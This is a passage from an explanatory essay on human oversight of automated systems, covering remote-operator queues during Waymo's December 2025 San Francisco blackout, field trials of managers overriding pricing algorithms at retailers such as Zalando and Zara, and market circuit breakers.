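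Institutions are also slow, even when they agree on what to do. The UK's regime for "critical third parties", such as cloud companies on which many banks depend, came into force in January 2025. It lets regulators oversee these companies directly once the Treasury designates them. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained in April 2026 that the powers were "sitting unused". A minister replied that the government expected to make its first designations that year. In November the FPC was still stressing the importance of putting the regime into operation.

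Such delays matter less when officials write rules than when they must apply them. The FPC meets only a few times a year, which is often enough to set a threshold but too seldom to stop a run that lasts an hour. For fast events, an institution has to delegate its power beforehand, either to software, as Danielsson and Uthemann suggest, or to a duty officer who can use it without calling a meeting. An elected city council could decide in advance who may mark out a geofence, how large it may be and how many hours it lasts. The officer could then act at once within those limits, and the council could review her decision the following week.

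## Can people respond in time when many requests arrive together?

A person can prevent harm only if she finishes acting before it becomes irreversible. She has to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision, so her time budget is

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{execute}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

where *T*<sub>harm</sub> is the time from the start of the problem until nobody can undo the damage. It may be a fraction of a second or several weeks.

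### Markets, roads and supply chains

Suppose a broker's faulty program sends 50 orders a second, each buying $10,000 of shares. Even if a trader notices and reaches the kill switch within 30 seconds, the firm will already own $15 million of shares. Nobody can check individual orders at that speed, so brokers rely on fixed limits. But a trading halt can give people time for larger decisions, as the 15-minute market-wide halts of March 2020 did for exchanges and regulators.

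A driverless car has to make its fastest decisions by itself. When it must brake for a child, it has well under a second to react. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs remote staff who advise its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if they work abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels four to seven metres.

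People often have more time to respond when a car blocks a street, sometimes several minutes. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who got into a Waymo car after about 30 seconds, then needed nearly a minute to take manual control and drive it into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. But it involved only one car, and an officer was beside it with the company already on the line.

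In a supply chain, people usually have hours or days to respond. The garden company's buyer could wait until the following afternoon to decide about the compost. But even a long deadline is too short if enough requests arrive together. A buyer who spends five minutes on each order can review about 90 in a working day. If a port closes and the software drafts 900 changed orders overnight, she needs ten working days to review them.

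### How many machines one person can serve

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one operator can serve. The usual estimate is

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{T_{\text{unaided}}}{T_{\text{request}}} + 1$$

where *T*<sub>unaided</sub> is how long a machine runs without help and *T*<sub>request</sub> is how long the operator spends on each request. If a car drives for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, she can help 40 other cars while the first one drives, so the fan-out is 41.

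This estimate assumes that requests are independent and evenly spread. If all 41 cars send a request at the same moment, the last one waits 20 minutes. Even independent requests sometimes bunch together by chance, so a prudent company gives each operator fewer cars than the formula allows. The problem is much worse when requests share a cause. If every traffic light in the district goes dark and each car sends a request every two minutes, the fan-out drops from 41 to 5.

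In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. If every car were driving and each request took 30 seconds, a car would have to run unaided for about 21 minutes between requests, on average, for the agents to keep up. No one outside the company knows whether Waymo's cars do so. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

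### What a surge does to the queue

Some illustrative numbers show how quickly a queue can grow. Twenty operators who take 30 seconds per request can clear 40 requests a minute. On a normal day 20 arrive each minute, and hardly any of them wait. Then a power cut raises the number to 100 a minute. The queue grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes for an operator. With λ for the number of requests that arrive each minute and μ for the number the operators can clear, a request that arrives *t* minutes into the surge waits

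$$T_{\text{wait}} = \frac{(\lambda - \mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

The time budget must include this wait. If a stopped car begins to do irreversible harm after five minutes, every request that arrives more than three minutes and 20 seconds into the surge will be answered too late.

The delay also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 20 a minute after those ten minutes, the operators shorten the queue by only 20 a minute, so they need another half hour to clear it.

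The operators could keep up by spending 12 seconds on each request instead of 30. Nobody would wait, but the operators' checks would be much more superficial, and a manager who watches only the length of the queue would not notice.

The example exaggerates how long the queue can get. A car that is already waiting does not usually send another request, so 500 cars cannot produce a queue of 600. But a stopped car may trap the cars behind it, which then need help too.

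### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. According to Smart Cities Dive, the utility said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later. Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases a car first waits for a remote agent to confirm that it may cross. Waymo (2026) described how its cars handled a power outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. For several hours the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, the agents fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions until an agent answered. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped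 up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

Three days after the blackout, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog and delayed the company's answers. Outside experts had at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile phone connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Only Waymo has the records that could confirm its account, but a backlog fits the long trouble-free period better than a network failure at the start of the outage would.

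*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which was also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, records three cases in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department. At 2:20 p.m., well before the surge, the first crew to reach the burning substation had to move a car that was in the way. Another car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A third car blocked a fire engine's route to a burning building. At 5:32 the city had messaged companies to avoid that area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

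Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself and got through almost at once, but a city's emergency service can't depend on the mayor calling an executive. In an earlier incident, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls about cars near an emergency and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

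The city's own staff were also busier than usual. Emergency operators received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the fire department's calls rose by 58 per cent. The power cut therefore stalled more cars and left dispatchers and firefighters less time to deal with them.

Waymo took nearly an hour after the surge began to suspend service, and the suspension then took time to have an effect. The city received most of its reports of stalled cars between 6 and 8 p.m. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. He called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. Waymo's representatives later said they had waited because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because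 the utility's forecasts of when power would return had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waiting is reasonable if power is expected back in 20 minutes, but it is harder to defend after four hours, especially as Waymo had already begun sending cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power.

### Stopped cars or stoppages?

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds in which a robotaxi could not proceed without outside help. Only 829 of the company's cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so they averaged nearly two stops each. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, which mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars.

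Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Somebody had to retrieve the other cars, which agrees with the authority's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals. Some of those cars had already parked out of the way of traffic.

The count of 1,593 stops is a poor measure of the harm. It includes stops with ordinary causes, such as a busy merge or a stationary car ahead, and Waymo doubts that help was necessary in every case. It also counts a two-minute stop the same as a 50-minute stop. Similarly, the figure of 7,000 crossings does not show how long each car waited before it crossed. Dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless because many of the stops were unrelated to dark signals.

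SFMTA counted 42 separate reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one driverless car. In seven cases a Waymo car blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late. SFMTA thinks these figures are too low because its staff were too busy to record everything.

Waymo has not said how many agents were on duty on 20 December or how many could help cars in San Francisco, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The figure of 70 agents dates from February 2026 and covers all of Waymo's cities, with staff divided among Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 70 had helped cars in San Francisco and taken 30 seconds per request, they could have answered one request from each of the 829 cars in about six minutes. A staff shortage alone therefore explains the long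 delays only if far fewer agents were available, each request took much longer, or the cars sent many requests each.

The queue may also have been badly managed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests could lengthen delays beyond what the shortage alone would cause. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have to free one particular car before advice to another would work. Smith said he was speculating, but the six-minute calculation makes his suggestion more plausible.

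### The March 2026 hearing

At a conference held by the state regulator on 9 January, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It treated the number of stoppages as confidential but disclosed it three weeks later.

On 2 March a committee of San Francisco's elected supervisors questioned Waymo. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, accepted full responsibility for the communication failures. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo agreed that city crews should not have to move the cars, but its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators the company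 had per car on the road, or when it would have more staff. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, compared the 50 minutes a dispatcher had waited with the 30 seconds he said a new state law would allow.

The supervisors could not order Waymo to change anything, because the state regulates robotaxis. Waymo had told the state regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the regulator's current rule-making needed to address. SFMTA asked for compulsory emergency plans that expand with the fleet, exercises in which companies test those plans with the city, and data on how many stoppages occur, where they happen and how long they last. SFMTA has the better argument, at least on data, because nobody outside Waymo can work out how often help came too late without knowing how long the stoppages lasted.

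### Four remedies

Waymo's main change reduces the number of requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now mark an area as blacked out and tell its cars, which then don't need to contact an agent at a dark signal. In the illustrative surge of 100 requests a minute, this change would have to eliminate at least 60 a minute to stop the queue from growing.

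Waymo introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and without them, any mistakes the agents would have caught go uncorrected. The company could estimate how many from its records by checking how often agents told a car not to cross when it would otherwise have gone. If they almost never did, the confirmations mostly added delay. Agents also make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information, according to Markey's office. The main weakness of dropping confirmations is that it helps only with problems Waymo has anticipated. A car that can cross dark junctions by itself may still need help in a flood.

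Waymo says it has also introduced triage, which changes the order in which cars get help but doesn't shorten the queue. Suppose 20 of the 600 waiting cars are blocking ambulances, fire engines or buses. Twenty operators could answer those 20 requests first, in 30 seconds, and everyone else would wait only 30 seconds longer. But the operators would need to know which cars to answer first, and in December the dispatchers who knew about some such cars were stuck on hold. Triage therefore depends on the city having a quick way to mark a car as urgent, preferably without going through the same telephone queue.

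Extra staff are the obvious remedy and probably the most expensive. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to make companies keep backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the illustrative surge, the company would need 50 operators instead of 20 to keep up. With 40, the queue would still grow, but a request arriving after ten minutes would wait two and a half minutes instead of 15. The extra operators would have little to do on most days but would have to start work within minutes when a surge began. Cities can share a reserve, since a blackout in San Francisco does not affect Phoenix, but a faulty software update could affect both. Extra operators will not help if the mobile network fails.

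The remaining remedy is a safe default for when nobody answers. The garden company could leave a suspicious payment in its account, but a car that waits at a junction is already causing harm. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that cannot reach remote staff in time will often pull over. Engineers call the safer state it is aiming for a "minimal risk condition". Smith has campaigned for the industry's definitions to include a minimum standard for that condition. He says a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as fully driverless.

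A car could, for example, wait 60 seconds for an answer and then turn into a quieter street or park at the nearest free kerb. This carries some risk, and kerbs fill up when hundreds of cars do the same. But it needs no staff or connection, so it still works when the other remedies are overwhelmed.

The fleet as a whole needs a default too. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, but someone must still decide how to respond. The company could instead set a rule in advance, such as taking no new passengers once requests wait longer than two minutes. In the illustrative surge, the software would apply that rule after 80 seconds. The rule would sometimes suspend service needlessly and annoy customers, but cars already carrying passengers could finish their trips.

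### Fireworks and floods

The changes did not prevent another stoppage on 4 July 2026. Heavy traffic after the fireworks trapped dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a park in the north of San Francisco, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Remote agents cannot move a car with an empty battery, however quickly they respond. Tow trucks could not get through the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reported.

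The city had planned for the event and set up a geofence. Afterwards Lurie asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, adapt their service during emergencies, share live data with the city and prove in tests that their cars can cope with large events. Senator Edward J. Markey had already called for a federal investigation of remote operators and was working on a bill to restrict their use, according to his office.

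Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a November storm and caused traffic jams. Waymo paused its service after the jams had formed. Five days later, with more storms forecast for Thanksgiving, it announced a pause across the Bay Area in advance, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Stopping early costs Waymo fares and leaves some people without a ride, but it removes the need to answer requests from hundreds of cars at once. The company can do this only when it has a forecast. An earthquake would come without warning, and the cars already on the road would depend on their default behavior.

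## Do human overrides improve an algorithm's decisions?

A person who responds in time may still make a worse decision than the software would have. Much of the best evidence comes from retailers, because they make thousands of similar decisions a week and can measure the profit from each one.

### How an override helps or harms

An override can help when a person knows something the software doesn't, as the garden company's buyer did about the compost, or when the world has changed, as in the spring of a hosepipe ban. It can also help when the software works well but towards the wrong goal, for example by minimising the cost of holding stock without counting the hours that staff spend unloading lorries.

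But the same buyer might order 14,000 bags on Monday and 11,000 on Friday from identical figures, just because her judgement varies. If her manager complains about empty shelves but never about waste, she will tend to order too much. She can also overreact to good information. Suppose the software proposes 12,000 bags, but the shops could sell 14,000 because of a popular gardening programme. A buyer who has heard about the programme improves on the software's proposal if she orders 15,000 but does worse if she orders 20,000, even though she was right that the programme would increase demand.

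How far she should move the order depends on how reliable her information is. Let σ<sub>s</sub>² be the variance of the changes in demand that the software misses, and σ<sub>n</sub>² the variance of the errors in what she hears about them. If she moves the order by a share *k* of what she hears, her average squared error is

$$(1-k)^2\,\sigma_s^2 + k^2\,\sigma_n^2$$

This is smallest when *k* is σ<sub>s</sub>² / (σ<sub>s</sub>² + σ<sub>n</sub>²). If the errors have three times the variance of the changes, she should move the order by a quarter of the change she hears about. Moving it by more than half of that change would be worse than leaving the software's order alone.

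### Why ordinary comparisons mislead

Managers choose which of the algorithm's decisions to override, and they often choose those about products that are doing badly. A company that compares these products with the rest can therefore misjudge whether its overrides help.

Suppose the untouched products earn $100 each. The overridden ones earn $70, but would have earned only $60 under the software's decision. The overrides added $10 per product, yet the comparison makes them look like a loss of $30. Write *O* for the overridden products and *U* for the untouched ones, with a subscript 1 for average profit with an override and 0 for average profit without:

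$$Y_1^{O} - Y_0^{U} = \left(Y_1^{O} - Y_0^{O}\right) + \left(Y_0^{O} - Y_0^{U}\right)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the overrides, here $10. The second is the difference that would have existed without them, here −$40. Nobody can observe the $60, because the managers did override those products. If managers instead mostly adjust products that are already selling well, their overrides will look better than they are.

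Comparing the same product before and after an override doesn't solve this problem. When a manager cuts the price of a coat after an unusually bad week, sales often recover, but some of that recovery would have happened without the cut.

The best way to test whether overrides help is to let managers propose them as usual, then carry out a random subset. The results for the remaining proposals show what happens without an override. The company has to limit the comparison to products with a proposed override, since the others provide no evidence of what managers add.

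Even a random trial can mislead if products compete. Suppose a shop blocks the discount on one pair of boots and allows it on a similar pair. Some customers switch to the cheaper pair, and the comparison counts each switch twice, as a lost sale for one pair and an extra sale for the other. Roemheld and Rao (2024), in *Interference Produces False-Positive Pricing Experiments*, showed in simulations that this can overstate the effect of a pricing policy by up to 100 per cent, and they found similar results in real experiments. Researchers can reduce the problem by putting similar products in the same group.

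### New car parts and old ones

A US car-parts retailer used software to flag parts that sold too slowly to justify shelf space in a given store. The company's buyers could override the software and keep a flagged part, which they did more than half the time. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether the buyers were right. For 12 months the retailer followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

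Buyers' overrides cut profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but raised it by more than 23 per cent for products in their growth stage, which were new to the market. Overrides reduced profitability only for mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

The buyers' contacts with suppliers probably explain the difference. A new part has no sales history, so the software has little data to use. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, which orders them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore knows which parts are starting to fail well before an independent retailer sells any. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers discuss this frequently.

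The company could gain by keeping only some overrides, which the overall figure does not show. If growth-stage parts brought in a tenth of its profit, keeping only the overrides on those parts would raise total profit by about 2.3 per cent, whereas keeping all overrides lowers it by 5.77 per cent. The result also qualifies Ben Green's view that people mostly cannot tell when an algorithm is wrong. These buyers generally could not, except with a kind of product that the company can identify beforehand.

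### A cost that the software left out

In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 item-store combinations across five shops of one supermarket chain. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones, earlier than the software advised.

The software had left out the cost of handling goods inside the shop. Suppose it orders 60 cases for Tuesday and 160 for Friday, and the staff can comfortably unpack 110 a day. On Friday, 50 cases would sit in the back room while customers look at empty shelves. If a manager moves those 50 cases to Tuesday, the staff have 110 to unpack on each day, but the shop holds some stock for three days longer. The researchers concluded that managers were accounting for this work and for the extra sales that come from fuller shelves.

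The researchers then built a rule that learned from the managers' own changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, while keeping about the same number of days' stock. The idea is that experienced managers are roughly right on average but inconsistent from day to day, so a rule fitted to their decisions keeps the good judgement and drops much of the noise. The study did not assign overrides at random, so it is weaker evidence on profit than the car-parts trial, but it supports Herrmann's advice that an organisation should change its software if people keep making the same correction.

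The same method has worked for salespeople. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, 2023) modelled how each salesperson at an aluminium retailer set prices. In a field experiment, showing salespeople the price from their own model raised profits. The model lacked whatever they knew about that day's customer, but its consistency more than made up for this. A related thesis, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, found human judgement better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients, which fits the result for new car parts.

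### Blocking overrides at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has run the biggest of these trials. Each week its software sets a discount of up to 70 per cent for each product in each country. Category managers, who each cover one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, may then lower the price further. Other managers approve these changes in batches that can contain thousands of products and check only whether the overall level of discounts suits their country. Overrides affected about 7 per cent of daily prices but 15 per cent of revenue.

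*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on around 700,000 products, in which the company blocked managers' overrides of the software's prices for randomly chosen groups of similar products. To limit the risk, the first experiment included only the less promising half of the proposed overrides. The researchers ranked the overrides by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the software's price. This experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and the category managers did not know about it.

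Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30 per cent, cut sales by 65 per cent and increased profit by 237 per cent. The profit increase looks more dramatic than it is because the percentage is calculated from a small base. With the overrides in place, half of this sample would have made a loss, partly offsetting the other half's profit.

The second experiment blocked all overrides across 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. The table shows how blocking affected profit on products with an approved override. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors Huelden and colleagues report.

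| Overrides blocked | Change in profit | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13 per cent | −29 to +4 |
| The half with worse predicted margins | +11 per cent | −9 to +30 |
| The half with better predicted margins | −32 per cent | −54 to −11 |

Blocking all the overrides had no clear effect on profit, though it cut revenue by 38 per cent. Blocking the better half of them reduced profit on the affected products by about a third.

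The worse half of these overrides is comparable to those in the first experiment, yet blocking them produced a gain of 11 per cent, which might be due to chance, compared with 237 per cent in the first. The first result is therefore a poor guide to how much a company can normally expect to gain. Both trials were also short, and a two-week trial may miss later costs. A shop that sells far fewer coats this fortnight has more to clear next month, perhaps at a lower price.

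The bad overrides probably did harm because managers set one discount for all countries. A manager who sees boots piling up in Spain might cut their price by 40 per cent everywhere, including in countries where they are selling well at full price. When the company blocked overrides, prices varied more between countries.

Huelden and colleagues suggest an explanation for the good overrides. Zalando's software has guardrails, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, which protect the company from a bad forecast. Sometimes the forecast supports a bigger discount than the guardrail allows. If a manager independently wants the same discount, the company has a reason to exceed the limit. Huelden and colleagues believe this happened but did not test it separately. If they are right, the manager's main contribution is a second opinion on whether to trust an unusual forecast.

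Under a simple rule based on this ranking, Zalando would allow overrides with good predicted margins and block the rest. The rule needs no new software, but the predictions come from the same kind of forecast that the manager is trying to correct. If she knows that a film star wore a certain jacket last night, the forecast doesn't include that information, so the rule may block the override that uses it. A company that adopts the rule should let managers appeal with a stated reason.

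### A better algorithm against the old mixture

Zalando later tested a new pricing algorithm for sales campaigns such as Black Friday. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes 23 trials in 12 countries during 2023 and 2024. In each trial, the company priced one group of products with the new algorithm and a similar group by its previous method, in which managers adjusted discounts from an older system. Profit was about 6 per cent higher with the new algorithm (95 per cent range: 0.8 to 11 per cent). Revenue and the number of items sold did not change measurably.

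The trials changed both the algorithm and the managers' role, so they don't show that overrides made decisions worse. The older system made weekly forecasts, which are too slow for a six-day campaign, while the new one forecasts daily. Nobody compared the new algorithm with and without managers' overrides. Most of the researchers also worked for the company whose product they were assessing.

The new system chooses the discount that maximises long-term profit plus α times the revenue from the sale, and managers choose α. If they set it at 0.2, the company gives up €1 of long-term profit for every €5 of extra revenue. Managers can also intervene by hand in unforeseen circumstances such as the Covid-19 pandemic. Their job has changed from pricing individual shoes to deciding how much the company values revenue relative to long-term profit, which can't be determined from sales data.

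### Selling everything at Zara

Managers sometimes override software because they still work as they did before they had it. Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, introduced software in 2008 to recommend price cuts in its clearance sales. A pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by almost 6 per cent. But *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that managers in the 2010 winter sales followed the recommendations only 61 per cent of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46 per cent where a franchise did.

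Managers usually deviated from the software's recommendations by cutting prices further. Before the software arrived, they had cut a price whenever the remaining stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and many kept doing so. In Zara's own countries, each extra week that the stock would last made a manager nearly one percentage point more likely to deviate. Yet selling everything is often a mistake. A shop that sells 90 of its 100 coats at €50 takes €4,500, while one that sells all 100 at €40 takes €4,000. The managers' pay rose with revenue, so their incentives were sound, but unsold stock was easier for them to see than the revenue they could lose by cutting prices.

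Zara first responded by showing managers a revenue measure on screen, which made no clear difference. A year later it added the manager's own figure from the previous year for comparison, and franchise managers then followed the software about 9.5 percentage points more often. Zara made the change everywhere at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to compare franchises with countries where Zara runs the stores itself. The rate of following the software rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed it least and fell by nearly 5 among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern may be due to extreme scores moving back toward the average.

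Managers who agree with the software more often also do not necessarily have better judgement. Revenue rose as managers deviated less from its recommendations, but no experiment tested which deviations lost money, and a few may have been excellent decisions.

### Overrides in the laboratory

Companies often permit overrides because people would otherwise refuse to use the software. Two laboratory experiments found that permitting overrides does make people more willing to use it, but can also have drawbacks.

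*Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment in which Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict from short profiles how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could take advice from an algorithm or from an equally accurate human source. When they had to accept the advice unchanged, 66 per cent chose the algorithm. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

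The students were also less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did adjust it, they changed it by less. Oversight meant to catch serious errors should do the opposite. But the students, unlike a buyer with friends at a parts manufacturer, had no knowledge of their own that could have helped them judge the people in the profiles, so the experiment shows what to expect from reviewers who have no useful information to add.

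Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, gave 300 participants a pricing algorithm that had learned to collude. Each participant ran a firm with one competitor, and the cheaper firm won all 60 customers, who would pay up to 4 each. The algorithm charged 4 as long as the competitor did, charged 1 after any lower price, and returned to 4 once both firms had charged 1. Two firms that stay at 4 earn 120 each per round. A firm that undercuts with a price of 3 earns 180 in that round but only 30 in the next, when both charge 1, so over two rounds it earns 210 instead of 240.

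Participants' use of the algorithm was 29 percentage points higher when they could override it, but they then overrode it constantly. Each firm earned about 69 per round when both used the algorithm with overrides, compared with 120 when both had handed over control completely. By the last game, the average market price was 2.2 with overrides and 3.1 when no algorithm was available.

The overrides hurt the firms but benefited their customers. Anyone who claims that overrides improve decisions therefore needs to specify who benefits. A competition authority would welcome some overrides that a shareholder would want to block.

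These experiments also suggest that a company should sometimes tolerate slightly harmful overrides. If allowing them raises the share of managers who use the software from 60 to 80 per cent, the company gains overall as long as overrides reduce the software's benefit by less than a quarter.

### Which overrides to keep

An override should stand when the person can name a relevant fact that the software lacks, such as a supplier's warning or a local event. People should also be free to override decisions about new products and unfamiliar customers, because the software has little history for them. When managers keep making the same correction, the company should first check whether the software omits a real cost, as the supermarket's did, and, if so, change it. If managers are following an old habit, as at Zara, the company should show them the result that matters in a form they can compare.

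The remaining overrides are the many small adjustments managers make to the algorithm's numbers for familiar products because those numbers look wrong. Most of the evidence suggests that these adjustments don't improve decisions. A company can block them, or apply a random half and compare how much each half earns.

Such a test needs many decisions. If the profit on an order typically varies by $500 and overrides add $50 on average, the company needs about 800 honoured overrides and 800 ignored ones before the gain is even twice its standard error. Zalando can collect that many in a week, but a chain of garden shops may need years and will have to judge overrides more by the reasons given for them than by statistics.

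The choice is harder when the algorithm keeps learning, because the prices a manager sets also change the sales data it learns from. The consulting firm Charles River Associates summarises an analysis in which early overrides are valuable because they improve what the algorithm learns, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors. Combining the two outperforms either alone only if the manager's judgement differs enough from the algorithm's to improve its learning, without being too biased. A company that blocks every override from the start might therefore save money now but end up with a worse algorithm.

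### From profit to safety

Retail trials measure average profit over a few weeks or a year, whereas safety often depends on avoiding a rare disaster. Suppose a control room's overrides cost $50 each on average in ordinary conditions, but a few prevent an accident that would cost $1 million. The overrides save money overall if more than one in 20,000 prevents an accident. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower than that, the operator would have to disregard about 60,000 attempted overrides and see no accidents.

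A retailer can test whether its buyers' overrides help by ignoring some of their decisions about brake pads at random, but a city should not randomly ignore an operator who tries to stop traffic entering a flooded tunnel. The city can instead replay recorded incidents in a simulator, with and without the operator's correction, or plant faults in an exercise and count how many the operator catches. These methods cover only the faults that somebody thought to include.

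The lesson about private information probably does apply to cities. An operator who can see water on a camera has the same kind of advantage as a buyer who talks to suppliers. If she sees only the figures the software already uses, she is more like the students in Zurich, and the city should not count on her to catch the software's largest errors.

Zalando's rule for blocking overrides is unsuitable for an emergency stop. The rule uses the software's forecast to judge a person's decision, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is a badly priced item. But if a traffic program wrongly registers a street as clear, it would also predict that stopping the program would not help, and so would block the operator when she was right. An emergency stop should therefore work regardless of the software's forecast.

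## Do automatic interventions contain a disturbance or spread it?

An emergency stop can work as designed and still do harm, because other people and programs rely on what it stops. A halted share has no current price, and a power station that disconnects no longer helps steady the grid. People who expect a stop may also rush to act before it happens.

### Calming a panic or hurrying it along

Suppose a false report that a drug company's factory has burned down sends its share price from $50 to $45 within a minute. Some trading programs sell because of the report, others because the price is falling. A five-minute trading halt gives the company time to deny the story and buyers time to place orders. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such falls to bank runs, and a halt interrupts the rush to sell before others do.

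If trading will stop when the market is down 7 per cent, an investor who needs cash today may sell at 6 per cent to avoid being unable to sell later. Her sale pushes the market closer to 7 per cent, and the next investor hurries to sell too, a pattern known as the magnet effect.

A trading pause can also hurt people who trade other assets. A dealer in a fund that holds shares in 500 companies works out the fund's value from their prices. If 100 of those shares have stopped trading, she has to guess what they are worth, so she offers worse prices or stops dealing.

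The magnet effect is hard to detect, because a price near a threshold is likely to reach it anyway. If a price moves at random with a standard deviation of *s* over the next few minutes, the chance that it touches a threshold *x* below it in that time is

$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{x}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *s* at half a percentage point, the chance is about 5 per cent when the threshold is one point away and 32 per cent when it is half a point away, though nobody has changed their behaviour. A magnet effect would make *s* itself grow as the threshold came closer. If *s* doubled to one point, the chance from one point away would already be 32 per cent. To measure the effect, a researcher therefore has to know how the price would have moved without the circuit breaker.

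### A market with and without a circuit breaker

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) use a model to make that comparison in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Their market has two groups of investors and one share, which pays out at the end of the day. The groups disagree about the payout, and their disagreement changes over time, so they keep trading. The more optimistic group borrows from the other to buy more of the share. If the price falls to a set level, trading ends for the day. The investors all know this rule and will not accept any risk of losing everything.

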